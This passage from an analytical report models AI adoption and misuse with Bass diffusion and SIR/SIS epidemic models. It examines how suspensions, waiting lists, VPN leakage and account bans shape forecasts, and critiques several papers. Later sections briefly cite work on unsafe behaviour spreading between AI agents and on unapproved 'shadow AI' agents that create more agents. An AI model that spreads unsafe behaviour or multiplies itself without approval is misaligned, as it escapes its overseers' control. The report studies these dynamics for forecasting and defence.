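Before the closure, D and F are equal. During the closure, F does not change, so the rate p + qF is constant and the undecided share shrinks by the same proportion every week.

Suppose access closes at the end of week 4 and reopens at the end of week 12. F(4) is 0.140, so the weekly rate among the undecided is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.140 = 0.062. Eight weeks later, the undecided share is

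1 − D(12) = (1 − 0.140) × e^(−8 × 0.062) = 0.524

and D is therefore 0.476. Subtracting the 0.140 who had adopted before the closure leaves 0.336 of the market on the waiting list. If all of them get in immediately, F jumps from 0.14 to 0.48.

After the jump, the weekly rate of new adoption is (0.02 + 0.3 × 0.476) × 0.524 = 0.085, compared with 0.053 just before the closure and the 0.063 it would have reached in week 12 without the closure. p and q have not changed. The rate is higher than before the closure because many more people now use the model and can recommend it. It is also higher than it would have been without the closure because over half of the market is still undecided. Without the closure there would have been more users, but only 26% of the market would have been left to persuade.

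The acceleration is short-lived because 0.48 is just past the point where new adoption peaks. From then on, adoption follows the original curve about 3.4 weeks late, a delay of less than half the eight-week closure. Eight weeks after reopening, F is 0.93, compared with 0.97 without the closure.

If a closure of the same length began in week 10, the weekly rate would instead fall, from 0.080 before the closure to 0.024 after it, because few people would be left to persuade. That is still higher than the 0.015 the rate would have reached by then without a closure.

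### When interest freezes or people give up

If nobody decides to adopt during the closure, the curve shifts eight weeks later. F is still 0.14 at reopening, and the weekly rate resumes at 0.053, lower than the counterfactual 0.063. Four weeks later, the rate is 0.085, while the counterfactual has dropped to 0.026. So even with no waiting demand, a forecast that "adoption will accelerate" would be wrong in the first week and right in the fifth.

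If 30% of those waiting have moved to substitutes, 0.235 of the market enters at reopening, and F jumps to 0.37 instead of 0.48. If those users never return, the weekly rate is then 0.069, and F can never exceed 0.90 because they make up a tenth of the final market.

Ho and colleagues describe such losses with a constant rate, l, at which waiting customers cancel. Losing 30% over eight weeks implies an l of about 0.087 a week, which means customers would wait an average of 11.5 weeks before cancelling. At that rate, cancellations overtake new arrivals after about 13.6 weeks, and the waiting list stops growing at 26% of the market. A sixteen-week closure would lose 52% of those who joined the list and release barely more people than an eight-week one, so a longer restriction does not necessarily produce a bigger rebound.

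The waiting list also grows more slowly when the restriction comes before a model's first release. There are no adopters yet to recommend the model, so in this version only p adds to the list. Eight weeks of waiting before launch would put 15% of the market on the list, compared with 34% in the example. GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly in this position before its public release.

All these waiting lists could be too long, because the example assumes that existing users keep recommending a product they can no longer use. In the telephone shortage, families who had a telephone kept it while their neighbours waited, but the Fable 5 suspension took the model away from existing users as well. If they stop recommending it, only 13% of the market is waiting at reopening, and F jumps to 0.27. South Korea's block on new DeepSeek downloads is closer to the telephone case.

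### Whether people who wait persuade others

Ho and colleagues assume that people on the waiting list have no influence. Jain and colleagues give them a coefficient of their own, which can be positive or negative:

rate among the undecided = p + q1 × (share waiting) + q2 × (share with the product)

If q1 equals q2, someone on the list persuades others as effectively as someone who has the product. The number of people who have decided to adopt then follows the ordinary Bass curve throughout the closure. In the example, 60% of the market would be waiting in week 12, and F would jump to 0.74, the level it would have reached without the closure.

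Jain and colleagues fitted their model to telephones in Israel from 1949 to 1987, where the average wait was 3.7 years. They estimated q1 at −0.31 and q2 at 0.26. The negative q1 means that each extra person waiting discouraged others from applying. They attributed this to negative word of mouth, but people may also have seen how long the queue was and decided not to join, which would look the same in the data. The finding may not carry over to AI, because Israelis had one supplier and waited years, whereas someone who can't get a particular AI model can use another the same day.

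With q1 at −0.3 in the example, 17% of the market would be waiting in week 12, about half as many as if those waiting had no influence. F would jump to 0.31.

Scarcity can also make a product more attractive. Patil and Shah (2008), in *Optimal Dynamic Production and Sales Plans for Innovations*, call this the hype effect and cite the Cabbage Patch dolls of 1983 and Nintendo's Wii console. These examples are weak evidence, because a product that many people want will sell out whether or not the shortage adds to its appeal. A ban might create curiosity in the same way, but these examples don't justify setting q1 above q2.

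### Limited computing capacity

A developer may not have enough computers to admit everyone at once. Suppose it can admit 10% of the final market each week. F then rises in a straight line from 0.14 while the list empties, and people continue to join the list at the back. During this phase,

F = 0.140 + 0.10 × s

1 − D = 0.524 × e^(−(0.062s + 0.015s²))

where s is the number of weeks since reopening. The s² term appears because every week's admissions add users who influence others. The list is empty when F equals D.

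The list takes seven weeks to clear. Dividing the 0.336 waiting by the weekly adoption of 0.10 gives only 3.4 weeks, but another 16% of the market joins the list in that time. Once it clears, weekly adoption drops from 0.10 to 0.045 almost overnight because no one is left waiting. An observer might mistake this drop for a loss of public interest.

Without the closure, weekly adoption would have peaked at 8.5%, so a capacity of 10% a week would always have been enough. The closure creates a shortage by concentrating demand on one date.

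Jain and colleagues assume instead that supply grows with the queue, so a fixed proportion of those waiting gets in each week. At a rate of 0.5 a week, admissions start at about 17% of the market a week and fall as the queue shortens. This might suit a developer that can rent more computers when demand is high, but a fixed limit is more realistic when computers are scarce everywhere.

Neither version quite fits a hosted AI model, because every active user keeps using the developer's computers, whereas a factory that has delivered a games console can use its capacity to make the next one. A fixed stock of computers therefore limits how many people can use the model at the same time, and the straight line requires the developer to keep adding machines. A developer can also ration use per person, as Anthropic did when it capped subscribers' use of Fable 5. Everyone can then start on the first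 day, and the shortage limits how many tokens each person can use instead of how many people have access. Raising the price can also shorten a queue. *Understanding Innovation Diffusion in the Presence of Supply Constraints and Price Feedback* includes price in a model of the Toyota Prius, a hybrid car that had waiting lists in the United States for years.

Some developers may admit people more slowly than their capacity allows. Kumar and Swaminathan (2003), in *Diffusion of Innovations Under Supply Constraints*, found that this can increase profit, because slower word of mouth avoids a later peak in demand that the firm couldn't meet. Ho and colleagues concluded instead that a profit-maximising firm should always sell as much as it can, because early revenue outweighs the loss of customers at the peak. According to Patil and Shah, the answer depends on how customers respond to shortages.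 If unserved customers leave at once, a firm should sell immediately when scarcity attracts other customers, and build up stock first when scarcity deters them. All three analyses concern profit, so they are of little help in assessing a developer that opens access gradually to watch for misuse.

### Leakage and the software-piracy model

People who get around a restriction can recommend the model too. The nearest precedent is the study of pirated software by Givon, Mahajan and Muller (1995), in *Software piracy*. In their model, N people own a computer, X of them have bought a program and Y have a pirate copy:

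dX/dt = [a + α(b1X + b2Y)/N] × (N − X − Y)

dY/dt = (1 − α)(b1X + b2Y)/N × (N − X − Y)

Outside influence, a, produces only buyers. Buyers persuade others at rate b1, and pirates do so at rate b2. Of the people they persuade, a share α buys the program and the rest copy it.

Givon and colleagues applied this to monthly British sales of spreadsheets and word processors from January 1987 to August 1992. They estimated that six of every seven users had pirate copies, but that pirates had generated more than 80% of new buyers. They warned that suppressing piracy could therefore slow legal sales.

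The 80% figure is less surprising given the study's other estimates. For word processors, the estimates of b1 and b2 were the same, so a pirate persuaded as many people as a buyer did. If six in seven users are pirates and all users are equally persuasive, pirates account for 86% of the persuasion. The study also inferred the number of pirates from the shape of the legal sales curve, because it had no direct count.

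Waters (2013), in *Variable marginal propensities to pirate and the diffusion of computer software*, re-estimated the model from the same data. For spreadsheets, he found that pirates were the only users with a significant influence on others. For word processors, his preferred version found that piracy only displaced sales. That version allows piracy to be unusually low in months when sales are unusually high, but it fits hardly better than his basic one (1286.4 against 1287.0 on the Akaike criterion, where lower is better). Another version, in which the errors grow with the market, fits better (1261.1), and the pirates' influence reappears in it. But none of the estimates of pirate influence for word processors is statistically distinguishable from zero, so we can't tell from these data whether word-processor pirates helped sales.

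Suppose that during an AI restriction, one in five people who decide to adopt the model gets in through a VPN and recommends it like any other user. By week 12, 8% of the market is using the model through a VPN and 31% is waiting. F is 0.52 after reopening, compared with 0.48 without VPN access. VPN access shortens the waiting list slightly but increases total adoption, because the VPN users persuade others.

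In the piracy model, someone with a pirate copy of the software never becomes a buyer, so each copy may replace a sale. A VPN user, however, can become an ordinary customer on the day the block ends, and may have been paying all along. *The dual impact of movie piracy* makes a related distinction between the sales that piracy replaces and the word of mouth it creates, which can be good or bad. Leakage could put people off if the VPN makes the AI model slow or unreliable.

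### Telling the variants apart

The table compares the variants from the same closure. The weekly rate excludes the one-off jump at reopening.

| | F just after reopening (week 12) | Weekly rate then | Weekly rate in week 16 | F in week 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.74 | 0.063 | 0.026 | 0.97 |
| Interest frozen | 0.14 | 0.053 | 0.085 | 0.74 |
| Waiting list, everyone admitted at once | 0.48 | 0.085 | 0.057 | 0.93 |
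| Same, but 30% lost for good | 0.37 | 0.069 | 0.055 | 0.80 |
| Same as the third row, but 10% of the market admitted a week | 0.14 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.88 |
| People waiting persuade others (q1 = 0.3) | 0.74 | 0.063 | 0.026 | 0.97 |
| People waiting put others off (q1 = −0.3) | 0.31 | 0.078 | 0.076 | 0.87 |

If the developer publishes weekly sign-ups to its waiting list, they show whether people waiting influence others, even before the restriction ends. In the example, sign-ups fall from 5.3% of the market a week to 3.2% by week 12 if people waiting have no influence. If they persuade others, sign-ups rise to 8.5% before falling, and if they put others off, sign-ups almost stop. News coverage can produce a similar rise, so a burst of sign-ups on the day of an announcement is weak evidence about q1.

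The figure to watch on the first day after restrictions are lifted is the number of first-time users. It does not jump under either frozen interest or limited capacity, but the two cases can be told apart within weeks. Adoption stays flat and then drops suddenly when capacity is limited, while with frozen interest it rises to a peak after about four and a half weeks.

Losses to substitutes are harder to detect because nobody knows the market size, m. A jump of 235,000 users could come from a market of a million that lost 30% of its waiting list, or from a market of 700,000 that lost nobody. Comparing the number of people who signed up with the number who started using the model helps to distinguish these cases. If 336,000 signed up and 235,000 started, about 30% dropped out. That figure may still overstate the loss to substitutes, since joining a list is free and some who join were never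 going to adopt.

Unlike real newcomers, leaked users use the service heavily from the first day, and their arrival coincides with a matching fall in traffic from the countries their VPNs had used.

Estimating p and q requires data from before the closure, so they can't be estimated for Fable 5. Fitting one ordinary Bass curve to the whole period is also a mistake. Ho and colleagues warn that ignoring a supply constraint biases the estimates of p and q, and therefore any demand forecast based on them. In the example, fitting such a curve would mean interpreting eight weeks without new users as a lack of interest, and the jump in week 12 as a burst of persuasion.

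## Model movement between states: compartment models

In the Bass model, people join but never leave. That is a fair simplification for a product's first months but not for misuse, because developers ban accounts, some people give up, and some banned users come back under another name. A compartment model can include these changes by dividing a population into states and setting the rates at which people move between them. The best-known versions come from the study of infectious disease. The misuse rates in the examples below are illustrative, not estimates.

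### The SIR model

Epidemiologists call the three states susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). For AI misuse, susceptible people can misuse the model but aren't doing so, infected people are misusing it, and recovered people have stopped for good. Misuse takes access, skill and a motive, so the population excludes most customers. S, I and R are the shares of this population in each state, and they add up to 1.

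Each active person reaches β others a week with whatever it takes to start. This might be a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards and that other people can copy. Only those who are still susceptible become new cases, so there are βSI new cases a week. Active people stop at a rate γ, so γI leave each week:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

Someone who stops at a rate of γ per week is active for 1/γ weeks on average. If everyone they reach is susceptible, they recruit β others per week, or β/γ in total, which is the reproduction number, R0. When only a share S is still susceptible, each active person recruits R0 × S others, and the number of active people grows only while that product is above 1. If R0 itself is below this threshold of 1, activity that starts with a few people dies out.

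With β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1 per week, a person stays active for ten weeks on average and R0 is 2. If only a few people are active at the start, their number at first doubles about every seven weeks. It peaks at 15% of the population, when half are still susceptible. After that, each active person recruits fewer than one other on average, and misuse eventually ends. By then, 80% of the population will have been active at some point.

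If nobody ever stops, γ is zero and the second equation becomes dI/dt = βI(1 − I). This is the Bass model with p = 0 (Fibich, 2016, *Bass-SIR model for diffusion of new products*). It is the simplest compartment model without recovery, because people move in one direction between two states. It needs at least one adopter at the start, since nobody adopts until someone else has when p = 0.

### Why cases rebound when limits end

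A restriction can reduce the number of cases while leaving nearly as many people susceptible as before. Suppose R0 is 2, 90% of the population is still susceptible, and only a few people are active. Without the restriction, each active person recruits 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 others.

A regulator then restricts the model enough to cut β from 0.2 to 0.05. Each active person now recruits 0.45 others, and after ten weeks the number of active people has fallen by 42%. But almost 90% of the population is still susceptible, so when the restriction ends, each active person again recruits about 1.8 others. The number of active people then grows by about 8% a week and returns to its pre-restriction level within seven weeks.

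The rebound would not happen if fewer than half the population were still susceptible, or if β stayed low after the restriction was lifted. A low β is plausible if the product comes back changed, as Fable 5 did with its new classifier. If such a change halved β from 0.2 to 0.1, each active person would recruit 0.9 others and misuse would keep falling. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate β for the product that returns, and data from before the restriction may not be enough to do so.

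### Account bans and the SIS model

A ban closes an account but leaves its owner able to open another. The SIS model (susceptible-infected-susceptible) describes this better than SIR, because people who stop being active become susceptible again. Only two states remain, so S is 1 − I and one equation is enough:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I) − γI

Misuse settles at I = 1 − γ/β, where new cases balance removals. If the spread rate β is 0.2 a week and the developer removes active misusers at a rate γ of 0.1 a week, misuse settles at 50% of the able population. Raising the removal rate to 0.16 lowers this to 20%, and raising it to 0.2 ends misuse, because R0 is then 1.

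When the removal rate is exactly at the threshold of 0.2, activity dies out slowly. If half of the able population is active at the start, a quarter is still active after ten weeks and 8% after a year. With a removal rate of 0.3, the share falls to 11% after ten weeks and to about 0.1% after a year. A developer that only just reaches the threshold could easily conclude after a few months that its policy had failed.

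The number of bans is a poor guide to progress in this model, because a fall in weekly bans could mean that enforcement has improved or that it has weakened. At a removal rate of 0.1, the developer bans 5% of the able population each week. At 0.16, it bans only 3.2%, because fewer people are active. Below 0.1, stricter enforcement produces more bans.

### People who start on their own

Some people begin misusing a model without copying anyone. They work out a method themselves or read about one in the news. If 1% of the inactive population starts this way each week, and removal is 0.2, the equation becomes

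dI/dt = (0.01 + 0.2I)(1 − I) − 0.2I

The first bracket has the same form as the rate p + qF in the Bass model. Setting dI/dt to zero gives 20I² + I − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is I = 0.2. Misuse now settles at 20% of the able population, whereas without independent cases it would eventually fall to zero. At the 20% level, 4% of the population starts each week and 4% stops, and a fifth of the new cases are independent.

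| Removal rate per week | Long-run level, spread only | Long-run level with independent entrants at 0.01 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 50% | 54% |
| 0.16 | 20% | 31% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 8% |

A higher removal rate still lowers the active share of the population, but there is no longer a threshold above which that share falls to zero. Even a small flow of entrants matters near the old threshold. At a removal rate of 0.2, cutting the flow to a tenth, or 0.001 a week, still leaves 7% of the population active.

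Independent entrants also make misuse return much faster after a restriction is lifted. With removal at 0.1 and 1% of the population active on the lifting date, misuse takes 39 weeks to reach 25% through spread alone. Adding entrants at 0.01 a week shortens this to 14 weeks, but misuse eventually settles at almost the same level. The entrant rate therefore matters more for forecasts of the first few months than for long-run forecasts.

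*Infectious Disease Modeling of Social Contagion in Networks* (Hill, Rand and colleagues, 2010) applied a model of this form to obesity, using data from the Framingham Heart Study, which has repeatedly examined people from a town in Massachusetts and recorded their friends, relatives and coworkers. Participants became obese at a rate of about 2% a year, plus half a percentage point for each obese contact, and obese participants stopped being obese at about 4% a year. These rates imply an R0 of roughly 0.35, so obesity could not sustain itself through contacts alone. The model still predicts that obesity will level off at about 42% of the population, with a plausible range of 25% to 54%. Removing the influence of contacts would lower this by only about 7 percentage points. Similarly, an R0 below 1 for AI misuse would not be evidence that misuse was about to disappear.

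The same thing happens with products. In Fibich's model, which combines Bass and SIR, the whole market eventually adopts as long as p is above zero, however quickly adopters "recover". Recovered adopters stop influencing others but may well keep using the product. With the previous section's p of 0.02 a week, half the market would adopt within 35 weeks even if nobody recommended the product. Fibich would reserve SIR for diseases and rumours that start from a single case. A follow-up, *Diffusion of new products with recovering consumers* (Fibich, 2017), again calls SIR inappropriate for new products.

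### When the choice of states decides the forecast

The SIR model assumes that people who stop misusing the AI model never start again and that nobody new becomes able to misuse it. Under these assumptions misuse always ends, so an SIR forecast that misuse will burn out assumes its own conclusion. In the SIS model, people who stop can start again, and misuse never ends if R0 is above 1.

In *Epidemiological modeling of online social network dynamics*, Cannarella and Spechler (2014) wrongly forecast that Facebook would lose 80% of its peak users between 2015 and 2017. They treated users of a social network as infected and former users as recovered. They reasoned that people leave because their friends have left, so they made the rate of leaving proportional to the share who had already gone. When fitted to Google searches for MySpace, a network that had risen and collapsed, their model had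 a squared error 75% lower than the plain SIR model. They then fitted it to searches for Facebook to produce the forecast.

Facebook's owner, Meta, reported 1.86 billion monthly users at the end of 2016, up 17% from a year earlier, and an average of 1.40 billion daily users in December 2017, up 14%. Searches may have been a poor measure of use, since people who open an app don't need to search for it. But better data could have changed only the forecast's date for Facebook's extinction, because the model always predicts extinction, as Cooney, Prieto-Castrillo and Bar-Yam (2016) showed in *Analysis of Infectious-Recovery Epidemic Models for Membership Dynamics of Online Social Networks*. They built an extension in which any share of users can remain.

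### Synthetic data, sceptics and shadow AI

Recent papers have applied similar models to AI, mostly without fitting them to data. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, studies what happens when AI models train on text that other models wrote, which can reduce the quality and variety of their output. The paper links two SIR models. In one, bodies of text are clean, contaminated or cleaned up. In the other, AI models are clean, contaminated or retrained. Contaminated models contaminate text and contaminated text contaminates models, so the reproduction number combines the rates for data (D) and models (M):

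R0 = √[βD × βM / ((γD + μD) × (γM + μM))]

Here β is the rate of contamination, γ the rate of cleaning or retraining, and μ the rate at which old text or models drop out of use. The square root appears because contamination takes two steps to return to text, first from text to models and then from models to text. With Wang's baseline R0 of 2.62, one full loop multiplies contamination by about 6.9. An optimistic scenario gives an R0 of 1.10 and a pessimistic one 6.63.

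All three are above 1, but they come from assumed scenarios. Wang estimated the contamination rate for text from six data points, and obtained the cleaning rate by multiplying the accuracy of detectors, about 85%, by a rough figure of 12% for the share of platforms that use them. Wang calls this calibration illustrative and does not fit the equations to any observed spread of contamination. The paper also includes experiments in which GPT-2 was trained repeatedly on its own output. After seven rounds on purely synthetic text, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real text, rose from 34 to 127. When half the text was real, it rose only to 36. These results support the claim that contamination does damage, at least in a small model, but not the estimated rates of spread.

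Two other results from Wang's paper carry over to misuse. Cleaned text can become contaminated again, so Wang prefers a version in which recovered items return to the susceptible state. These returns don't change R0, which describes the first cases, before anything has recovered, but they affect what happens later. Wang also simulated individual models and bodies of text, and the equations matched the simulation closely (R² of about 0.97) when the models and texts were all similar. When a fifth of the models had ten times the traffic of the rest, R² dropped to 0.29. Misuse is probably at least as uneven, because few groups are skilled.

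*Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (Chung, Chaddha and colleagues, 2026) describes SEIZ, a model that includes sceptics, for the spread of false stories produced with generative AI. People who encounter a spreader either start spreading the story at once or hesitate. Those who encounter a sceptic either become sceptics or hesitate. In the equations, everyone who hesitates eventually becomes a spreader, so a sceptic's failed attempt to debunk the story can add to its spread. Spreaders never stop spreading, so the model would need a way for them to leave that state before it could represent account bans.

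Chung and colleagues fit no models themselves but cite comparisons in which SEIZ matched social-media data better than SIR. These comparisons are weak evidence that SEIZ makes better forecasts. SEIZ has six adjustable parameters and SIR has two, so SEIZ should match past data better even if its forecasts are no better.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, consider AI agents that employees run without their employer's approval. These agents create scripts and automations, some of which are agents too and create more. The stock X of unapproved tools changes each month according to

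X next month = (1 − δ + σφ) × X + ρ × A

The number of employees using unapproved agents is A, and each creates ρ tools a month. A share φ of the tools are agents, and each agent creates σ more tools a month. The employer retires a share δ of the tools each month. The number of tools grows exponentially once σφ exceeds δ, that is, once agents create new tools faster than the employer retires old ones. The ratio σφ/δ works like a reproduction number.

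In the paper's example, σφ is 0.10. If the employer retires 5% of tools a month, the ratio is 2 and the stock eventually grows by 5% a month. Retiring 15% lowers the ratio to 0.67 and stops the exponential growth. The stock then settles at ten tools per employee rather than falling to zero, because employees keep creating tools, just as independent entrants kept misuse going in the SIS example. Above the threshold, growth never slows, because the model has no equivalent of a susceptible population that runs out. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this. They chose all the values for illustration and know of no measurement of σ.

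### What to observe before forecasting

Of these models, only the obesity study estimated its rates by following the same people from one state to another. Comparable estimates are missing for AI. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) model how unsafe behaviour spreads between AI agents. They distinguish behaviour that starts spontaneously from behaviour that spreads from other agents, and say that researchers still have to measure contact, recovery and R0. A forecast of misuse needs four quantities: the number of people capable of misuse and the rates at which they start, stop and resume it.

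A developer may know that 400 people are actively misusing its model but not how many are able to. If 2,000 are able, misuse has settled at 20% of them, which in the SIS model without independent entrants means that R0 is 1.25 and the removal rate has to rise by a quarter to end misuse. If 800 are able, misuse has settled at 50%, R0 is 2, and the removal rate has to double. Lifting a restriction can also increase the number of people able to misuse the model by giving access to people who never had it, so a figure from a vetted group of users is weak evidence about the general public.

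A model of misuse has to separate new misusers who copied others from those who started independently. With a removal rate of 0.2 a week, misuse settles at 20% if the spread rate is 0.25 and nobody starts independently, or if the spread rate is 0.2 and people start independently at a rate of 0.01. The developer would see the same number of active cases and bans in both situations, but raising the removal rate to 0.25 would end misuse in the first and only reduce it to 12% in the second. To tell them apart, the developer has to find out where new misusers got their methods, for example by checking whether their prompts match ones already in circulation. Whether AI use spreads by contact at all is a separate empirical question.

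Misusers exit when they are banned, lose interest, finish what they set out to do or move to another model. A developer sees the last three as an account that has gone quiet, but a move to another model only relocates the misuse. The removal rate also has to account for misusers whom the developer never detects. If half of active misusers face bans at a rate of 0.2 a week and the other half never do, the average removal rate starts at 0.1 a week and falls as undetected misusers make up more of those who remain.

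Whether the SIR or SIS model is more accurate depends on how often banned people return. If some never do, misuse eventually stops unless new people become able to take part. Developers can estimate the rate of return by linking new accounts to banned ones, for instance through payment cards, though they will miss people who hide the connection.

The return of former misusers matters most after a full suspension like Fable 5's. Nobody is using the model when it comes back, so I, the number of current misusers, is zero, and an SIS model without independent entrants would predict that misuse never resumes. A realistic forecast therefore has to start with the former misusers who come back and the people who start on their own.

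## Test whether adoption is contagious, and where the disease comparison fails

The Bass model and most compartment models assume that existing users bring in new ones. In the Bass example above, with p at 0.02 and q at 0.3 a week, existing users account for 82% of adoption. If the true share is close to zero, a suspension loses a product almost no recommendations, and the forecast changes. An S-shaped curve doesn't show whether users influence each other, because adoption can follow the same curve when they don't.

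### S-curves without contagion

Suppose the highest price each business will pay for a model follows a bell curve with a mean of $10 per million tokens and a standard deviation of $3. The price starts at $18 and falls by $1 a month. At first 0.4% of businesses find the model worth buying. After four months 9% do, after eight months 50%, and after twelve months 91%. These shares follow an S-curve even though no business influences another.

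A suspension from month 4 to month 12 has a very different effect here than in the Bass model. If the developer's price has fallen to $6 when access returns, use jumps immediately from 9% to 91%, the level it would have reached without the suspension. If the price is still $14, use returns to 9% and stays there. In the Bass example, use jumped from 14% to 48% of the market at the end of an eight-week closure.

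Advertising can also produce an S-curve if the campaign grows. If the weekly rate among non-adopters is 0.02 in week 1, 0.04 in week 2 and so on, adoption is steepest around week 7 and passes 60% in week 10. A campaign of constant strength can't produce an S-curve, because new adoption falls from the first day as fewer non-adopters remain and the most responsive people adopt first.

### Young's three mechanisms

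In *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, Young (2009) compared contagion, social influence and social learning. He worked out which features of an adoption curve hold even when people differ in almost any way.

Contagion works as in the Bass model, where the weekly rate among non-adopters is p + qF. Dividing that rate by F, the share who have adopted, gives

new adopters ÷ (adopters × non-adopters) = q + p/F

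with all three groups measured as shares of the population. This ratio can only fall as F rises. In the Bass example it drops from 0.44 when F is 0.14 to 0.33 when F is 0.74. If people differ in p and q, it still always falls. Young also proves that under contagion, adoption can't accelerate once half of the population has adopted.

The ratio can distinguish curves that are hard to tell apart by eye, such as two that Young plots together: a Bass curve with q = 0.75 and p = 0.0025, and a curve that follows dF/dt = F^1.2 × (1 − F). Between 10% and 50% adoption, the ratio falls by about 3% for the Bass curve and rises by 38% for the other, so no contagion model of this kind could have produced the second curve.

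Under social influence, each person adopts once a certain share of the population has done so. If G(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, then

dF/dt = k × [G(F) − F]

where k is the speed at which people act once use has reached their threshold. Adoption starts with those whose threshold is zero and stops at the first level where G(F) = F. It can grow faster than exponentially on the way, or stall early. For example, suppose 10% of teams adopt a model regardless and the rest do so once they see 20% using it. Adoption stops at 10%. If a free trial lifts use to 25%, everyone eventually adopts. A full suspension would reset visible use to zero, and without another trial it would recover only to 10%.

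Social learning requires evidence that the product works. People adopt once they have seen enough good results among earlier adopters, so what matters is accumulated use, R, and not current popularity:

dF/dt = k × [G(R) − F], where R is the sum of F over time

Young derives how much evidence a person needs from four things: how pessimistic they are at first, how firmly they hold that view, how much they would actually gain, and how many results they hear about. Suppose a tool costs 10 and yields a benefit of 15, but a team expects a benefit of only 5 and gives that guess as much weight as four observed results. The team will adopt the tool after hearing of about four typical results, which takes longer if it hears of few results.

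In this model, adoption slows at first because the initial optimists run out before their results have convinced many others, but it can then accelerate sharply. The slowdown may not occur if results arrive in batches, as they did for American farmers who tried hybrid corn and saw the outcome at harvest. Benchmark results published on release day may have a similar effect for AI models.

| | At the very start | After half have adopted | During a full suspension |
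|---|---|---|---|
| Constant outside influence | Slows | Slows | People keep deciding at the same rate |
| Contagion | Can accelerate | Can't accelerate | Recommendations may stop with use |
| Social influence | Can accelerate or stall | Can accelerate | Visible use disappears |
| Social learning | Slows, then can accelerate | Can accelerate | Evidence stops growing but remains |

Ramp's figures for business use of AI don't fit contagion well. The monthly gain grew from August to October, although more than half of the businesses were already paying for AI. Contagion at constant rates can't produce that acceleration, even if some businesses will never adopt. But three months of data could be noise, and fewer businesses dropping AI would produce the same pattern. An outside change, such as new products from SpaceXAI, is a more likely cause than a sudden increase in recommendations.

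Young assumes a large population whose members meet at random, and he warns that the shape of the curve cannot replace data on individuals. A falling price can also produce any of the patterns in the table.

### Tests on individual adopters

For decades the best-known evidence of contagion in adoption was *Medical Innovation*, in which Coleman, Katz and Menzel traced when 125 doctors in four Illinois towns first prescribed tetracycline, an antibiotic, in the 1950s. They concluded that the drug had spread through the doctors' professional and social ties. In *Medical Innovation Revisited*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) added newly collected data on drug companies' advertising to the original records, and found that the effect of contagion disappeared once they controlled for marketing. Aggressive marketing had probably reached many of the doctors at about the same time, which can look like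 doctors copying one another.

Later studies of doctors did find contagion after controlling for marketing. *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar et al., 2011) found it in a market where companies were actively promoting the product. Its strength depended on how much the earlier adopter used the product and whether the later adopter saw themselves as an opinion leader. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, a study of doctors in Manhattan, put the social multiplier of marketing at about 11%. For every 100 adoptions that marketing causes directly, doctors' influence on each other adds roughly 11, compared with about 440 added by existing users in the Bass example.

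Friends also adopt the same things because they are alike. If programmers take up a coding model much faster than other people and mostly know other programmers, an adopter's friends will adopt unusually often even if nobody recommends anything. Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) measured this effect in the adoption of a new mobile service among 27.4 million users of an instant-messaging network. They matched users who had an adopter among their friends with users who had none but whose behaviour, demographics and location made them equally likely to have one. Methods without this matching had overestimated influence by 300% to 700%, and similarity explained more than half of the apparent contagion. Matching can only account for traits in the data, so even the reduced estimate of influence may be too high.

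Adoption rarely spreads online through the long chains that a reproduction number suggests. Goel, Watts and Goldstein (2012) traced who had passed what to whom in seven settings, including games, messaging tools and links on Twitter. The vast majority of cascades were small and ended within one step of the person who started them. Even in the largest, most adoption often took place one step from a few prominent people. If the lifting of a restriction followed this pattern, use would surge after the announcement and then fade, with little growth from user to user. The pattern may apply less to office software, which colleagues can take months to pass on.

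Some behaviour spreads only by complex contagion, in which a person adopts after several contacts have done so. Centola (2010) tested this by placing 1,528 volunteers in artificial online networks and inviting them to join a health forum when a contact joined. Everyone had the same number of contacts, but in the clustered networks those contacts were also linked to each other, while in the random networks the links were random. A disease would spread faster through random links, because each one tends to reach new people. But the forum spread about four times as fast in the clustered networks, and reached 54% of people there compared with 38% in the random ones.

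In a staged reopening, 1,000 invitations to whole teams could therefore produce more adoption than 1,000 invitations to people scattered across companies, if adopting an AI tool takes the same reinforcement as joining the forum did, which is uncertain. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026) simulates firms that copy visibly successful competitors. In its calibrated setting, where each firm observes few others, adoption doesn't behave like complex contagion in the strict sense. One conspicuous success may therefore persuade a firm that would ignore several mediocre ones, although a simulation can't establish that real firms decide this way.

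### AI agents that mention capabilities

In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) fitted an epidemic model to AI agents. They collected 370,737 posts from the first twelve days of Moltbook, a social network where every account belongs to an AI agent that a person has set up. They searched the posts for mentions of 47 capabilities, which they sorted into benign (such as Python), dual-use (such as automated trading) and risky (such as exploits).

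The study uses an SIS model, in which a community becomes active when an agent mentions a capability and susceptible again when discussion stops. It reports reproduction numbers of 3.53 for dual-use capabilities, 2.33 for benign ones and 1.26 for risky ones. All three come from the formula

R0 = 1 / (1 − f)

where f is the share of agents that had mentioned a capability in the category by the end of the twelve days. The denominator is less than 1 whenever f is above zero, so a single mention is enough to put R0 above 1. Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge this and ask readers to compare the categories instead.

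The formula is soundly derived from the steady level of activity in an SIS model without independent entrants. But f includes every agent that ever mentioned a capability, even those that had stopped, and it would be just as high if each agent had come up with the topic independently. The result also depends on which agents are counted. The main results use the 18,350 agents that mentioned at least one of the 47 capabilities. With all 46,872 agents, the formula's result for dual-use capabilities drops from 3.53 to 1.39.

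The same formula undermines the paper's finding that the spread resists suppression. Zerhoudi and colleagues state that cutting transmission by some percentage cuts R0 by the same percentage. A 30% cut would then lower R0 from 3.53 to 2.47, and a 70% cut would lower the risky category's R0 from 1.26 to 0.38. They report 2.01 for the first case and 1.03 for the second, which also includes faster recovery. Their figures match a different calculation, which reduces f and applies the formula again. In the first case, a 30% cut lowers f from 71.7% to 50.2%, which gives an R0 of 2.01. This method cannot produce an R0 below 1, however strong the intervention.

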